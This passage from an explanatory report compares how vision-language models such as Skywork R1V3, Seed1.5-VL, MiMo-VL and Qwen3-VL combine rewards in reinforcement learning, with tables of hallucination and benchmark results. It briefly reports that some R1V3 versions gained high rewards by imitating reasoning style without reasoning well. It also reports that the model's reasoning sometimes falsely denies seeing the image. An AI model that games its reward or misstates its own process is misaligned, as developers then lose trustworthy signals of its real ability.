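| Training | Hallucination rate | MMMU | MathVista | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.1 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 54.6 |
| MPO | 8.7 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 60.6 |
| MPO, then GRPO | 9.1 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 62.6 |

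Adding GRPO to MPO raised the hallucination rate by 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The gap between fine-tuning and MPO is much larger, but its size is uncertain because the report gives the fine-tuning rate as 12.1 per cent in the table and 18.4 per cent in the text. Skywork warns that too strong a reinforcement signal can cause visual hallucinations, and suggests that visual reasoning calls for "creative interpolation" between parts of an image. The table provides little evidence for either idea. GRPO also used the summed reward, so the experiment can't show whether the rule or the learned score caused any increase.

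R1V3's reasoning, like R1V2's, sometimes includes a statement that the model can't see the image, even though it then discusses what the image shows. This happened on 47 of 900 MMMU questions. Accuracy was 51.1 per cent on those questions and 77.3 per cent on the rest. Skywork thinks the statement disrupts the reasoning, but harder images might cause both the statement and the errors. R1V3's reward covers only the final answer and the format, so it penalises the statement only when the answer is also wrong.

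Skywork found that some versions of R1V3 earned high rewards on familiar problems by imitating the style of reasoning without reasoning well. Skywork chose between versions by measuring how uncertain each one was at words such as "Wait", where a new line of thought can begin. Versions that were more uncertain at these words tended to score higher on MMMU.

### The systems side by side

A dash marks a detail that the comparison leaves out and doesn't mean that the developer has kept it secret.

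| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Reward model | How the signals join | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL | Rules | Judge with a reference answer | Generative, compares two answers | One reward per prompt, mixed in each batch | Long reasoning lowers 3D detection |
| MiMo-VL | Rules | Separate text and multimodal models | Scalar | One reward per task type | Counting and location gain less than in separate training |
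| Keye-VL-1.5 | Rules, or a judge with a reference | Learned reward | Generative, with or without written reasoning | MPO, then two rounds of reinforcement learning | — |
| Skywork R1V2 | Rules | Skywork-VL Reward | Scalar | MPO, then a sum of rewards | Accuracy falls when MPO runs too long |
| Skywork-R1V3 | Rule or language model | None in reinforcement learning | Scalar, only for filtering data | Weighted sum of accuracy and format | Reasoning denies seeing the image |
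| InternVL3.5 | — | — | — | MPO, then GSPO | — |
| Qwen3-VL | Rules | VLM or language model as judge | Generative | Rule or judge, depending on the task | Rare faults are slow to correct |

No experiment reported for Seed1.5-VL, MiMo-VL or the two Skywork models compares routed and summed rewards by training the same policy with each. The models also differ in size, data and training algorithm, so their benchmark scores can't show which method is better.

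### Reports from 2026

Chinese developers have continued to publish details of their reward systems, as Zhipu did for GLM-5V-Turbo. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) covers the reward system and the optimisation algorithm in separate sections, and treats longer step-by-step reasoning and coordinated parallel reasoning as separate parts of reinforcement learning. In June 2026, Kuaishou followed Keye-VL-1.5 with a model for long video and agentic tasks, described in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). Agentic tasks are likely to make combining rewards harder, because an agent may take many actions before a rule can check whether it has succeeded.
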